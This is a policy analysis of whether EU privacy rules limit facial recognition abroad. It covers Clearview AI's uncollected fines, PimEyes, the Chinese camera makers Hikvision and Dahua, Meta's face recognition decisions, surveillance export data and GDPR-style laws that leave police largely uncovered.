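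Clearview did not contest the decisions in the EU. JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024) reports that the Dutch fine became final because the company never filed an objection. This suggests that Clearview did not expect to pay, since a company that did would normally try to reduce the fine.

### Why nobody can collect the fines

*How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had paid none of its fines and found no sign that the company had deleted Europeans' data as ordered.

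If a company ignores a GDPR fine, the state that issued it can seize the company's money or property on its own territory. The GDPR therefore works reasonably well against Google, Amazon and Meta, which have large European businesses. Clearview has no known office, assets or representative in the EU, so a European regulator would need an American court to enforce a fine before it could take money from Clearview's American bank account.

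American courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, such as a debt between two companies, but generally not another government's fines or taxes. A 2021 study for the EDPB, which Solomon cites, put GDPR fines in this second, public-law category and concluded that they may be unenforceable abroad without a treaty. The EU has no such treaty with the United States. Compensation that a European court awarded to a private person might be easier to enforce, but each claimant would have to prove harm, and an American court could still question whether the European court had authority over Clearview.

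Greece's data protection authority could not deliver its notice to Clearview AI. It sent the notice through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, and a consular document from September 2024 recorded that no representative of the company came to receive it. Italy also got no reply through its consulate. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that in 2025 the Italian regulator Guido Scorza said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview officially. He suggested that an American judge could then issue an enforcement order. This plan depends on an American agency helping a foreign government against an American company, at a time when the US administration opposes European penalties on its technology firms.

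Officials at the Greek authority told Solomon that they had considered a formal reprimand but chose a €20 million fine for its symbolic weight, and one of them said, "We don't expect to get the payment."

With Clearview's money out of reach, European authorities have turned to its managers. The Dutch regulator has investigated whether it can hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Section 63 of Austria's data protection law does so for some violations. Prosecutors have tools that regulators lack, including cross-border requests within the EU, and an executive who travelled to Europe could risk arrest. But a complaint is just a request for prosecutors to act, and Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria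 for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported only the filing.

### Did Clearview leave the European market?

Clearview stays out of Europe. It says it has no customers in the EU, and its service appears to be accessible there only through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. It also has no establishment in the UK and offers no services to customers there, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's account of the British case. It may be too strong to say that Clearview left Europe, because it never fully launched there. It told the Italian regulator that it had only tested the Italian market and had finished by March 2020, according to Biometric Update.

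It is unclear whether the GDPR ended the tests. They stopped two months after the New York Times exposed the company and long before any of the fines, so bad publicity may have been enough. The GDPR better explains why Clearview hasn't come back, because regulators can punish its European customers, which, unlike Clearview, have offices and budgets in Europe. Sweden's regulator fined the country's police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority warned in 2024 that organisations working with the company could expect "hefty fines" (Fortune, 2024).

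The GDPR has therefore probably constrained European police, who can't safely buy Clearview's service. That doesn't show whether it constrained Clearview's business with police forces outside Europe.

### Did Clearview change anything elsewhere?

Clearview's database grew throughout the period of the fines. The New York Times put it at more than three billion images in January 2020, and the EDPB reported over 30 billion in May 2023. Clearview claimed more than 50 billion on its website by September 2024 and more than 60 billion by October 2025. These are all worldwide totals from the company, which has a commercial reason to give a high number, and they don't show how many of the people are Europeans. But Clearview says it cannot tell Europeans apart, so it has very probably added new images of them too.

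Clearview's American business has also continued. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the US immigration agency ICE was still paying for Clearview. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using it months before publishing a notice for six accounts to investigate missing persons. *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina, September 2026) describes a tool Clearview is testing that starts from a face match and searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts. European regulators objected to the use of photographs to identify strangers, and this tool would extend that practice.

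One small possible exception is a case before the Hamburg data protection authority, in which Clearview claimed to have deleted certain data. Solomon points out that this is hard to reconcile with the company's position that EU law doesn't apply to it. It also shows that Clearview can remove a particular person's data when it knows whom to look for.

Deleting a whole population's data is harder. Hoan Ton-That, then the chief executive, said that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French, and that it is "therefore impossible to delete data from French residents". This is partly an excuse, since the company could at least exclude websites with French addresses or photographs whose location data points to France. But many pictures carry no such clue.

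If he is right, Clearview's database is non-divisible, which Bradford's theory treats as the condition most likely to spread an EU rule worldwide. A company that cannot separate Europeans' faces from everyone else's should have to apply the European rule to all of them. The rule did not spread, because non-divisibility matters only to a company that wants to stay in the European market or that Europe can force to comply. Clearview had few European sales to protect and could not have earned any by complying, since a version that needed consent from everyone in its 60 billion photographs would not be a viable business. In practice the GDPR bans Clearview's product outright, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected bans to have little effect abroad.

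An American state law did more than the GDPR to change what Clearview does outside the EU. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting face data and lets individuals sue. In May 2022 Clearview settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under that law, and agreed to stop giving most private companies access to its database anywhere in the United States, not just in Illinois. According to noyb, businesses such as Walmart and Bank of America had used the database before then. American courts could enforce the settlement, and Clearview had American revenue to protect.

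Illinois law didn't shut Clearview down either. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over 'Illegal Database'* (2024) reported that a later group of American lawsuits ended in a settlement that lawyers estimated could be worth more than $50 million. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. According to Biometric Update, they did so partly because the plaintiffs could end up with nothing if the company lost value, and because the settlement put no meaningful limits on what Clearview does. Even when a court has jurisdiction over Clearview, the parties may settle for money and leave the database alone.

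### The British case

Clearview has fought only one of the European decisions, the British one. The courts have spent three years on whether the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had any power over the company, not on whether its database is lawful. The case concerns both the EU and UK versions of the GDPR because some of the scraping took place before Britain switched to its own version after Brexit.

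In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview. *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, explains that the tribunal found the company within the GDPR's territorial scope, because its work relates to monitoring people in the UK. But it found the company outside the law's material scope (the kinds of activity it covers), because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the GDPR does not regulate.

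The Upper Tribunal reversed the second finding in October 2025. It held that the exclusion for activities outside EU law protects matters that member states have reserved to themselves, and doesn't cover a private company merely because its customers are foreign governments. It also read "monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting data that somebody may later use to profile a person, even if no human is watching. The law also covers a company whose data handling relates to monitoring by someone else, so Clearview cannot avoid it by arguing that its customers do the searching.

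Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* makes the best argument against the exemption that Clearview wanted. The GDPR exempts some police work because the Law Enforcement Directive governs it instead. No European law governs an American agency, so if the agency's private supplier were exempt too, the Europeans in the database would have no protection. The ICO's orders apply to a company's collection of photographs and not to the conduct of any foreign police force, although Clearview's side is reasonable to worry about one country's regulator interfering with another country's policing.

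Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment has been reported since. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three questions:

- Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK? If it does, Clearview loses the appeal.
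- If not, does its work relate to monitoring by its customers?
- If so, does it escape the law because those customers are foreign states?

Rijo relies on the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the regulator, so this account may not present Clearview's case at its strongest.

If the ICO won, the case would go back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law, four years or more after the fine. The ICO would then have the same difficulty as the Greek authority in collecting the money. The order to delete could matter more than the £7.55 million. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that the order could end its business. The company has reason to exaggerate, but the argument follows from its claim that it can't sort faces by country. If Clearview had to delete every British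 face, and could do so only by deleting far more, a British order would change surveillance in the United States by shrinking a database that American police use. That would require an American court's help or Clearview's voluntary compliance.

### PimEyes

PimEyes sells a similar search to the public. Anyone can upload a photograph of a stranger and within seconds see pictures of similar faces, with links to the pages where they appear. People can use it to check where their own pictures have gone, but stalkers can use it just as easily. A subscription in Germany costs €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day, according to Köver (2026), *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

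Clearview avoids European customers, but PimEyes advertises to them. The GDPR applies to PimEyes because it offers a service to people in the EU, and the AI Act applies because it supplies the EU market. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping. That ban probably doesn't cover Clearview, which doesn't supply its system in the EU and, as far as anyone knows, has no users there.

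PimEyes has moved its legal home repeatedly. It started in Poland, where the GDPR would have applied because the company was established there, and a regulator could have visited its office. It later moved to the Seychelles, and a Georgian businessman now owns it. Solomon reported that privacy experts believe it is registered in Belize. The GDPR still applies to PimEyes while it has European subscribers, but each move makes it harder to find somebody to fine. The moves are consistent with an attempt to avoid EU law, but nobody has shown that EU law caused them.

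PimEyes disputes that the rules on biometric data apply to it. It told IrpiMedia that it does not process such data and only compares images by "photo indexing". Its website advertises "advanced face recognition technology" and calls the service "GDPR Compliant". Köver reports that the service measures features of a face and compares them with templates of billions of other faces, which is biometric processing.

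When the AI Act's ban took effect, Germany had no agency to enforce it. The government did not give the job to the Federal Network Agency, the telecommunications and energy regulator, until the summer of 2026. In October the agency told Köver that it does not comment on planned or current proceedings, so it may be investigating. It had received one complaint about PimEyes, but it can act without one and could begin by demanding documents to establish whether the ban applies. The agency had been in the role for only about four months, so its silence is weak evidence that it is reluctant to act, but PimEyes has operated openly for more than 20 months since the ban began.

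The agency would have more leverage over PimEyes than the regulators who fined Clearview had over that company, because PimEyes takes payments from Germans, and the companies that process those payments generally have European business of their own. Pressure on them might make PimEyes give up its European customers. The cheapest way for PimEyes to do that would be to block European visitors and keep its database, which would still let anyone outside the EU search for the face of someone in Berlin.

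## Do suppliers from outside Europe change their products because of EU rules?

Some suppliers from outside Europe have added privacy features because of EU rules, but there is little sign that any of them gave up a surveillance function worldwide for that reason. Dahua, a Chinese camera maker, built a tool for masking faces in response to the GDPR and offers it in Australia too. Yet five years after the GDPR took effect, Dahua was selling cameras in the EU that could detect skin colour. When companies have withdrawn a face recognition function everywhere, press reports and American lawsuits are the more likely causes.

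### Who supplies the world?

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) built a database of international sales. They began with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 index of AI surveillance from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and found that only 313 described a deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in the index, and of 2,878 more surveillance companies listed in a financial database. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year, and a person checked each entry. The database covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

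China had the most deals, with 250 (15%), followed by the United States with 215 (13%). Nearly three-quarters of the deals came from other countries. Beraja and colleagues give no total for Europe, but Germany alone had at least 124 deals, which made it second only to China in "smart city" systems.

The buyers differ more than the sellers. These are the averages for the 100 largest economies:

| Deals per buying country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
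|---|---|---|
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From everywhere else | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI, partly because they are richer. But after adjusting for wealth, distance and China's trade in other advanced technology, Beraja and colleagues estimate that China is about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. They found no such difference in American sales. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unusual political unrest. A typical increase in unrest raised the likelihood by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise.

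The count gives a deal for one building the same weight as a deal for a whole country, and Beraja and colleagues know the value of only about 5% of the deals. It also includes some deals that involve little or no facial recognition, such as Bosch's security system for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao. It leaves out sales that nobody announced, although American and Chinese companies have issued press releases even about sales to Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

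According to Biometric Update's *Carnegie report says facial recognition and AI surveillance spreading faster than thought*, the Carnegie index found 75 countries using AI surveillance in 2019, with Chinese companies supplying 63 of them and Huawei alone supplying 50. The best figures for more recent years come from company accounts. The Chinese camera maker Hikvision (2026) earned 27.2 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) abroad in 2025, or 29% of its revenue, and reported strong growth in emerging markets.

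These figures weaken the case that Bradford's market-size condition is met. All countries outside China together account for 29% of Hikvision's revenue, so Europe's share must be smaller. Hikvision still has European sales to protect, but some other vendors have none. The EU imposed sanctions on the Russian company NtechLab in 2023 over the use of its facial recognition against protesters in Moscow. Sanctions can cut a company off from European money and customers, but NtechLab never needed either to sell to its government customers.

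### What a vendor can switch off

A vendor that wants European customers still has to decide whether to sell the European version elsewhere. That decision depends mainly on the cost of a second version, which is very low for most of the functions that matter to the people on camera.

| Part of the system | How a vendor makes two versions | Who can change it after the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Live matching | A licence key | The vendor |
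| Maximum watchlist size | A licence limit | The vendor |
| Matching threshold | A different default setting | Usually the police |
| Detection of age, sex, ethnicity or clothing | Leaving out or disabling a separate program | The vendor, through an update |
| How long the system keeps images | A different default setting | Usually the police |
| Training data | Training the neural network again | The vendor, at high cost |
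| Core matching algorithm | Maintaining a second network | The vendor, at high cost |

Suppliers can therefore apply European limits on the items in the first five rows only in Europe. The items in the last two rows are harder to separate by market, but for these EU law mainly requires accuracy and better data, which don't limit surveillance.

A vendor can easily disable a function, but doing so may change little. The Russian video software company AxxonSoft had a face recognition product that used engines from two other Russian companies, Tevian and VisionLabs. These engines could label people by ethnicity. In 2021, *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* drew attention to this. It was published by IPVM, an American research group that tests and investigates surveillance equipment. AxxonSoft then said it had disabled the labels and removed every mention of them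 from its documentation. Its statement did not cover the engines, so Tevian and VisionLabs could go on offering the labels to other customers.

Switching off a label also leaves the rest of the software intact. A face template usually contains enough information to train a new classifier that guesses sex or ethnicity from it. So a vendor can truthfully say that its product doesn't detect ethnicity while supplying most of what someone would need to add that function later.

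### Dahua's global standard

Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Dahua said in a statement that the trade magazine asmag (2018) carried that it had applied the regulation's data protection standards to products it ships worldwide, including outside the EU. This sounds like a textbook example of the Brussels effect.

Dahua is one example of a supplier that has done this. On the *Privacy Protection* page of its Australian site, it says it developed a function that recognises and masks faces and bodies in camera footage to comply with the GDPR. Australian customers can therefore buy a privacy function that exists because of European law. The function spread beyond Europe because customers can leave it off, so Dahua loses no sales by including it, but this also means it doesn't constrain how anyone uses the cameras.

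The rest of the claim is hard to assess, because the GDPR mostly regulates whoever runs a camera, not the company that made it. A "GDPR-compliant" camera only makes it easier for its owner to comply.

IPVM's later findings seem to conflict with the announcement. Biometric Update's *Surprises in China's ongoing biometric surveillance of its Uyghurs* says IPVM reported in 2022 that the specifications of four Dahua cameras listed race and skin colour detection. In 2023 IPVM found cameras with "skin color analytics" on sale in Germany, France and the Netherlands. The Standard's *Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'* reports that a Dahua software guide sorted people into "yellow", "black" and "white", and that the company defended the function as a basic feature of smart security.

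The GDPR generally prohibits handling data that reveals someone's racial origin, but the prohibition applies to the shop or city using the camera, so Dahua could keep its skin-colour filter and let its customers carry the legal risk. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems in the EU that use biometric data to infer a person's race, and this ban also applies to suppliers. It is debatable whether a skin-colour filter infers race. If Dahua dropped the filter from its European catalogue after that date but kept it in its Kenyan one, that would be good evidence that the rule changes products only in Europe. If it dropped the filter everywhere, that would be some of the best evidence yet for a Brussels effect in surveillance.

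### Hikvision's removals

In 2019 Hikvision's Chinese website advertised a camera that could tell whether a person was Uyghur or Han Chinese, with at least 90% accuracy. IPVM asked about it, and Hikvision quickly deleted the page, which had been online for seven months.

Hikvision later told the Danish newspaper Politiken that it had removed its "recognition function" by updating the cameras' built-in software, and that no current product had it. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* gives good reasons to doubt this. Hikvision offered no proof. The guidelines of China's Ministry of Public Security include Uyghur recognition, and many Chinese police tenders require it, so a state-controlled company with large police contracts had a strong incentive to keep it. Hikvision's statement may also have referred to an older function that only sorted people into "ethnic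 minority" or not.

The New York Times reported in April 2019, citing an unnamed source, that Hikvision began phasing out minority recognition in 2018. If so, the Uyghur camera went on sale, or was at least listed on the website, after the phase-out began.

Tech Monitor reports that a Hikvision brochure for European customers also offered optional software for profiling faces by "gender, race/ethnicity, age", in partnership with a British start-up. Hikvision withdrew the brochure after The Guardian investigated, and said it had never sold the technology to British clients. The start-up denied working directly with Hikvision.

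In both cases Hikvision acted after journalists or researchers asked questions, without an order from any European regulator. EU law may still have played an indirect part, because a feature that European customers can't easily use lawfully attracts worse press in Europe. But the American Entity List, which restricted Hikvision's suppliers from October 2019, gave the company a much stronger financial reason to distance itself from Uyghur recognition. Outsiders saw only a web page and a brochure disappear, which costs nothing to arrange, and nobody outside the company has shown what happened to the software.

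### Facebook switched off face recognition twice

Changes to consumer products are easier to see, because anyone with an account can check whether a function is there. Facebook once suggested the names of people in users' photographs by comparing their faces with stored templates. In 2012, after an audit by the Irish data protection regulator, it agreed to delete EU users' templates and switched the function off in the EU, but kept it on elsewhere.

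In this case, EU law worked well inside the EU but had no effect outside it. Facebook knew which country each account belonged to, so it could easily keep two versions. In 2018 it brought face recognition back in Europe for users who opted in, because the GDPR allows it with consent.

In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system worldwide and delete more than a billion people's templates. Eight months earlier, a judge had approved its $650 million settlement of a class action under Illinois's consent law for face data, the same law that led to Clearview's settlement. The law lets individuals sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, without proving any further harm. If five million users had each claimed the lower sum once, the total would have been $5 billion.

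Illinois law is therefore the most likely legal cause of Facebook's decision. The draft AI Act targeted police use of live identification, not photo tagging. Facebook was also under other pressure. Its announcement cited public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators, and in the same weeks the company was dealing with a damaging leak of internal documents.

Companies don't always apply changes made for Illinois law elsewhere either. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, switched off some face filters on its apps only in Illinois and Texas. It could have done the same with photo tagging, but by 2021 tagging probably brought in little money and a lot of bad publicity, so shutting it down everywhere made more sense than defending it. A vendor whose main product is face recognition would weigh that choice differently.

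### Meta's glasses

Meta returned to face recognition with its smart glasses. In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that the company's AI app contained software called NameTag, which could identify people seen through the glasses' camera and alert the wearer. Meta had been saying publicly that it was still "thinking through" face recognition. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the code had been in the app since January and that the system was also designed to store unrecognised faces on the phone.

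The app was on more than 50 million phones. WIRED found that Meta removed the code the day after the article appeared. Meta denied that the timing was connected. In *VICTORY*, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credit public outcry for the removal. They have a stake in that explanation because they work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that had campaigned on the issue, but the one-day gap supports it. Mehrotra and Cameron (2026) report in *Privacy concerns grow as security researchers allege Meta's smart glasses contain code* that more than 70 advocacy groups had already demanded in April that Meta drop the feature.

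Meta never switched NameTag on anywhere, so we cannot compare what it offered in Europe and America. Both the GDPR and Illinois law would make it very hard to scan strangers without their consent, and either could explain Meta's caution. Meta may still launch the feature. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said it was exploring uses for face recognition in the glasses, including helping people with impaired vision. A launch that left out the EU and Illinois would show that Meta can vary this product by place, as it once did with photo tagging.

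Most of the European pressure came after the code was gone, and most of it concerned secret filming. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) describes the main steps. In October the European Data Protection Board said in a non-binding statement that makers cannot pass their legal duties on to wearers. In November the Dutch regulator advised consumers not to buy camera glasses for general use for now. A week later Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses, order changes to those already sold, and stop Meta training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The groups expect a ruling by 24 December.

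The Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide, is more likely for the hardware of Meta's glasses than for the software. The glasses have a small white light that blinks during recording, and in a study by the German group HateAid, 61% of adults did not recognise it as a recording signal. If a European court or regulator required a more obvious light, Meta would have to redesign the frame, and making two frames costs much more than keeping a function off in one country. A ban on training AI with recordings would be easier to confine to Europe, as long as Meta can tell where somebody made each recording.

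### The promises of 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on facial recognition within four days of one another in June 2020. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law governing it.

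The obvious trigger was George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer two weeks earlier and the protests that followed. The companies had also faced criticism since 2018, when the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs, including IBM's and Microsoft's, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

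A draft European Commission paper that leaked in January 2020 included a possible ban of up to five years on facial recognition in public places, so the companies knew that regulation might be coming. But the Commission dropped the idea within weeks, and the companies did not act until months later.

Beraja and colleagues count three of the 23 American companies in their data (Microsoft, IBM and Google) as having announced limits on exports of this kind. American exports leaned more towards mature democracies before 2018, when the first of these policies appeared, than over the whole period, so the policies don't explain why China sells more to autocracies. The data end in 2021, too early to show a slow effect.

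Microsoft made a change in 2022 that looks more like a response to EU rules. Its general online service stopped inferring emotions, sex and age from faces, for customers everywhere. The draft AI Act included special rules for emotion recognition at the time, and few customers would have left over the loss of these functions. Microsoft said that scientists do not agree on what an emotion is or how a face shows it, and that such functions invite discrimination. Concern about future EU rules may have contributed, but public evidence does not show how much it mattered relative to the stated reasons.

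### If one seller is barred, who steps in?

Railway stations in eastern India use software from Herta, a Spanish company. In the west, Indian Railways chose NtechLab, a Russian company. Biometric Update's *NtechLab supplies facial recognition for Indian Railways, but privacy legislation still pending* reports that NtechLab had nearly 500 cameras working at 30 of the busiest stations in Gujarat and Maharashtra, including Mumbai. The company said its system could recognise up to 50 people in a single frame, even if they wore masks.

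In Mumbai, the same customer can buy live face matching from companies in two countries, and one of those companies has no reason to care about EU law. Nobody barred Herta from Mumbai, so this isn't a case of one seller replacing another. The Spanish system also includes software from IDIS, the camera supplier, that detects loitering and abandoned objects, according to Biometric Update. If Herta withdrew, IDIS or the local integrator could look for another matching engine.

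Suppose a Spanish company offers a railway outside the EU face matching for €2 million, and a Russian company offers much the same for €2.3 million. If the EU banned the export, the railway would pay €300,000 more, the Spanish company would lose the contract, and passengers would be subject to much the same face matching. The ban would protect them only if the next-best product were much worse, much more expensive or unavailable. That is becoming less likely as the parts get cheaper, a trend that Feldstein (2022) describes for the market as a whole in *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*.

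A seller is not excused because other companies would supply the same system, just as a locksmith who knowingly helps a burglar is not excused because there is another locksmith nearby. Every seller could also make the same excuse. If companies in Spain, South Korea and Japan each sell because the others would, the buyer gets its system even though all of them might have preferred that nobody supply it.

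This is a strong argument about what Herta may do, but it doesn't show that a ban would help anyone in Mumbai. A defender of the sale could also argue that passengers are better off with a European supplier because it keeps better logs and has a reputation to lose. IPVM found that NtechLab's code included a "race" label, so the choice of supplier could matter. But that defence needs evidence, and Herta has not shown that the Indian stations have the better logs.

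Some parts of a system are also harder to buy elsewhere than others. Many companies sell matching software, but few make the advanced chips that train and run it. Installed systems are hard to replace too, so a rule that applied to updates would have more effect than one that applied only to new sales.

### Chinese finance and standards

The difficulty of replacing an installed system works in China's favour as well. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points to Huawei's surveillance networks in Serbia, Kenya, Pakistan and Laos, which tie governments to Chinese hardware, software and maintenance. Chinese companies often offer a complete system with the financing included, and a government with little money and few engineers will find that hard to refuse. *The EU has no equivalent offer attached to the AI Act.*

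Finance may matter less than this suggests. Beraja and colleagues found no link between how much Chinese aid a country receives, including official loans, and how likely it is to buy Chinese surveillance AI. China's tilt towards autocracies barely changed when they controlled for aid. Their figures may leave out credit from vendors, so cheap loans could still decide particular contracts. The Carnegie index found that 36 of the 63 countries with Chinese systems had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, but this is weak evidence that finance matters because well over half the world's countries had joined by the end of 2019.

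Police cooperation can also influence which surveillance functions buyers want. *Dark Path* (2026), an analysis of Chinese influence in El Salvador, describes how China's Global Security Initiative combines surveillance equipment with police advisers and training. Officers who learn policing with a particular system are likely to want its functions, even if the supplier doesn't advertise them in Europe.

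Those functions reflect what Chinese police asked for. In earlier work, Beraja and colleagues found that companies winning Chinese police contracts gained access to large amounts of government data and became more likely to export. According to IPVM, Hikvision and Dahua also helped write Chinese police standards for video surveillance that include recording a person's skin colour. This is the same mechanism as the Brussels effect, except that the requirements come from the Chinese government. Companies build products to the specifications of a large home market, then export them with those specifications.

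Chinese companies have tried to write international standards too. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The agency's standards are voluntary, but many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt them as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. World Trade Organization rules give these standards some further influence by requiring members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

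A standard of this kind can specify what a camera records and how systems exchange the data. That helps companies that already build to it, and it can make a function such as attribute detection look like a normal part of the product. Governments still decide in their own law whom the police may search for and who can stop them. Some, such as Kenya and Serbia, have both Huawei surveillance networks and data protection laws modelled on the GDPR.

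## When other countries copy EU law, does the copy bind their police?

The copy usually does not bind the police. Most countries now have a data protection law, and many modelled theirs on the GDPR. But the GDPR does not cover criminal investigations, which the EU regulates through a separate directive. Few governments outside Europe have copied that directive. Copied laws have stopped a digital identity card in Kenya and facial recognition in Brazilian schools, but they have done much less to limit police cameras.

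### How far the GDPR has spread

The most widely used count, Graham Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*, found that 172 countries had data privacy laws by March 2025, with an average of 5.4 more countries passing one each year since 2020. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* gives a more recent figure of 179 out of 240 jurisdictions, counting territories as well as countries. About 80% of the world's people live in those 179 jurisdictions.

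Some of these laws are decades older than the GDPR, so the totals overstate its influence. The newer laws are better evidence. Siegmann and Anderljung report that 13 countries passed their first data protection law in 2019 and 2020, another 13 updated theirs, and the GDPR influenced almost all of them. MLex's *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* counts more than 40 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America that passed new laws in the GDPR's first five years.

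"Influenced" can mean anything from a borrowed definition to a copied chapter. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, tried to measure the difference by comparing the laws' wording. On one of their scales, identical texts score 0 and texts with nothing in common score 1. India's Companies Act of 1956, a known copy of a British act, scores 0.147 against its original. Pairs of data protection laws average 0.386, which is closer to influence than to copying. Only 1.4% of pairs score below 0.2, although by a second measure, 14% are near-copies.

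McNicholas and Crum conclude that the laws are becoming more alike as countries adopt a simplified EU template, but that each country's law resembles its neighbours' laws more than the EU's. The GDPR requires an organisation to assess the risks to people before it begins large-scale monitoring of a public place. This is the clause that matters for cameras, and simplification can remove it. Zambia's law has a similar requirement. Neighbouring Zimbabwe's law lists much the same legal grounds for using data, but does not require a risk assessment.

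### Why the police rules stay behind

The EU adopted the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive together in 2016. Under the directive, police may use biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary. They must also assess risky projects in advance, keep logs and answer to an independent authority. These rules for police are in the directive, not the GDPR, so a government that copies only the GDPR leaves them out.

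Trade gives governments a stronger reason to copy the EU's data protection rules for companies than to copy limits on the police. The European Commission can declare that a country protects personal data adequately, and companies can then send data there from the EU without extra safeguards. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* cites a study in which digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries with such a decision. Exporters will lobby for a law that brings that benefit, but they have no comparable reason to lobby for limits on the police.

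Brazil obtained an EU adequacy decision without a police data law. The board of EU data protection regulators (EDPB) reviewed the Commission's draft decision in November 2025. Its *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) found Brazil's general rules closely aligned with the GDPR, but noted that Brazil had adopted nothing like the Law Enforcement Directive and that its data law covers police work only in part. According to MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions*, most of the board's suggestions concerned the government's access to data. The Commission adopted the decision on 26 January 2026. Kanstinger (2026), in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*, points out that the decision excludes transfers made solely for public security and law enforcement.

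The EU did consider the Brazilian police, since its test includes what a foreign government can do with data that arrives from Europe. But a police camera in Salvador films people there, and no European data is involved. Japan had to accept extra rules to get its decision, but those rules too protect only data received from the EU. The EU therefore has some influence over how a foreign government treats Europeans' data, but almost none over how it watches its own population.

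### Four laws compared

Brazil, India, Kenya and Serbia all have data protection laws that borrow from the EU, and all four have installed cameras that can support facial recognition. Their rules for the police differ a good deal:

| Law | How it treats the police | What still applies to them |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2018 | Excludes data used solely for public security, defence or criminal investigation | General principles, as the Supreme Court has extended them |
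| India, 2023 | Lifts most duties for work against any offence, and lets the government exempt whole agencies | Accountability and data security, unless the agency is exempt |
| Kenya, 2019 | Exempts processing necessary for national security or the public interest | Basic principles such as lawfulness and data minimisation |
| Serbia, 2018 | Sets separate police rules modelled on the EU directive | Most duties, including risk assessment |

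Brazil's legislators meant the gap to be temporary. The official text, Presidência da República's *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2018), provides for a specific law on police data, with measures that are proportionate and strictly necessary. Congress had still not passed one when the European regulators checked in November 2025. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that public bodies sharing personal data need a specific purpose and must share no more than that purpose requires. ANPD, the Brazilian regulator, says the lack of a police data law "does not grant broad and unrestricted authorization" to security agencies, but its role towards the police is mainly advisory.

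The Brazilian text is stricter about the police's contractors. A private company may handle police data only under the control of a public body, and it may not handle a complete police database unless the state owns all of its capital. This could matter in Paraná, where the state is privatising its IT company, Celepar, which could not run a complete police database once privatised.

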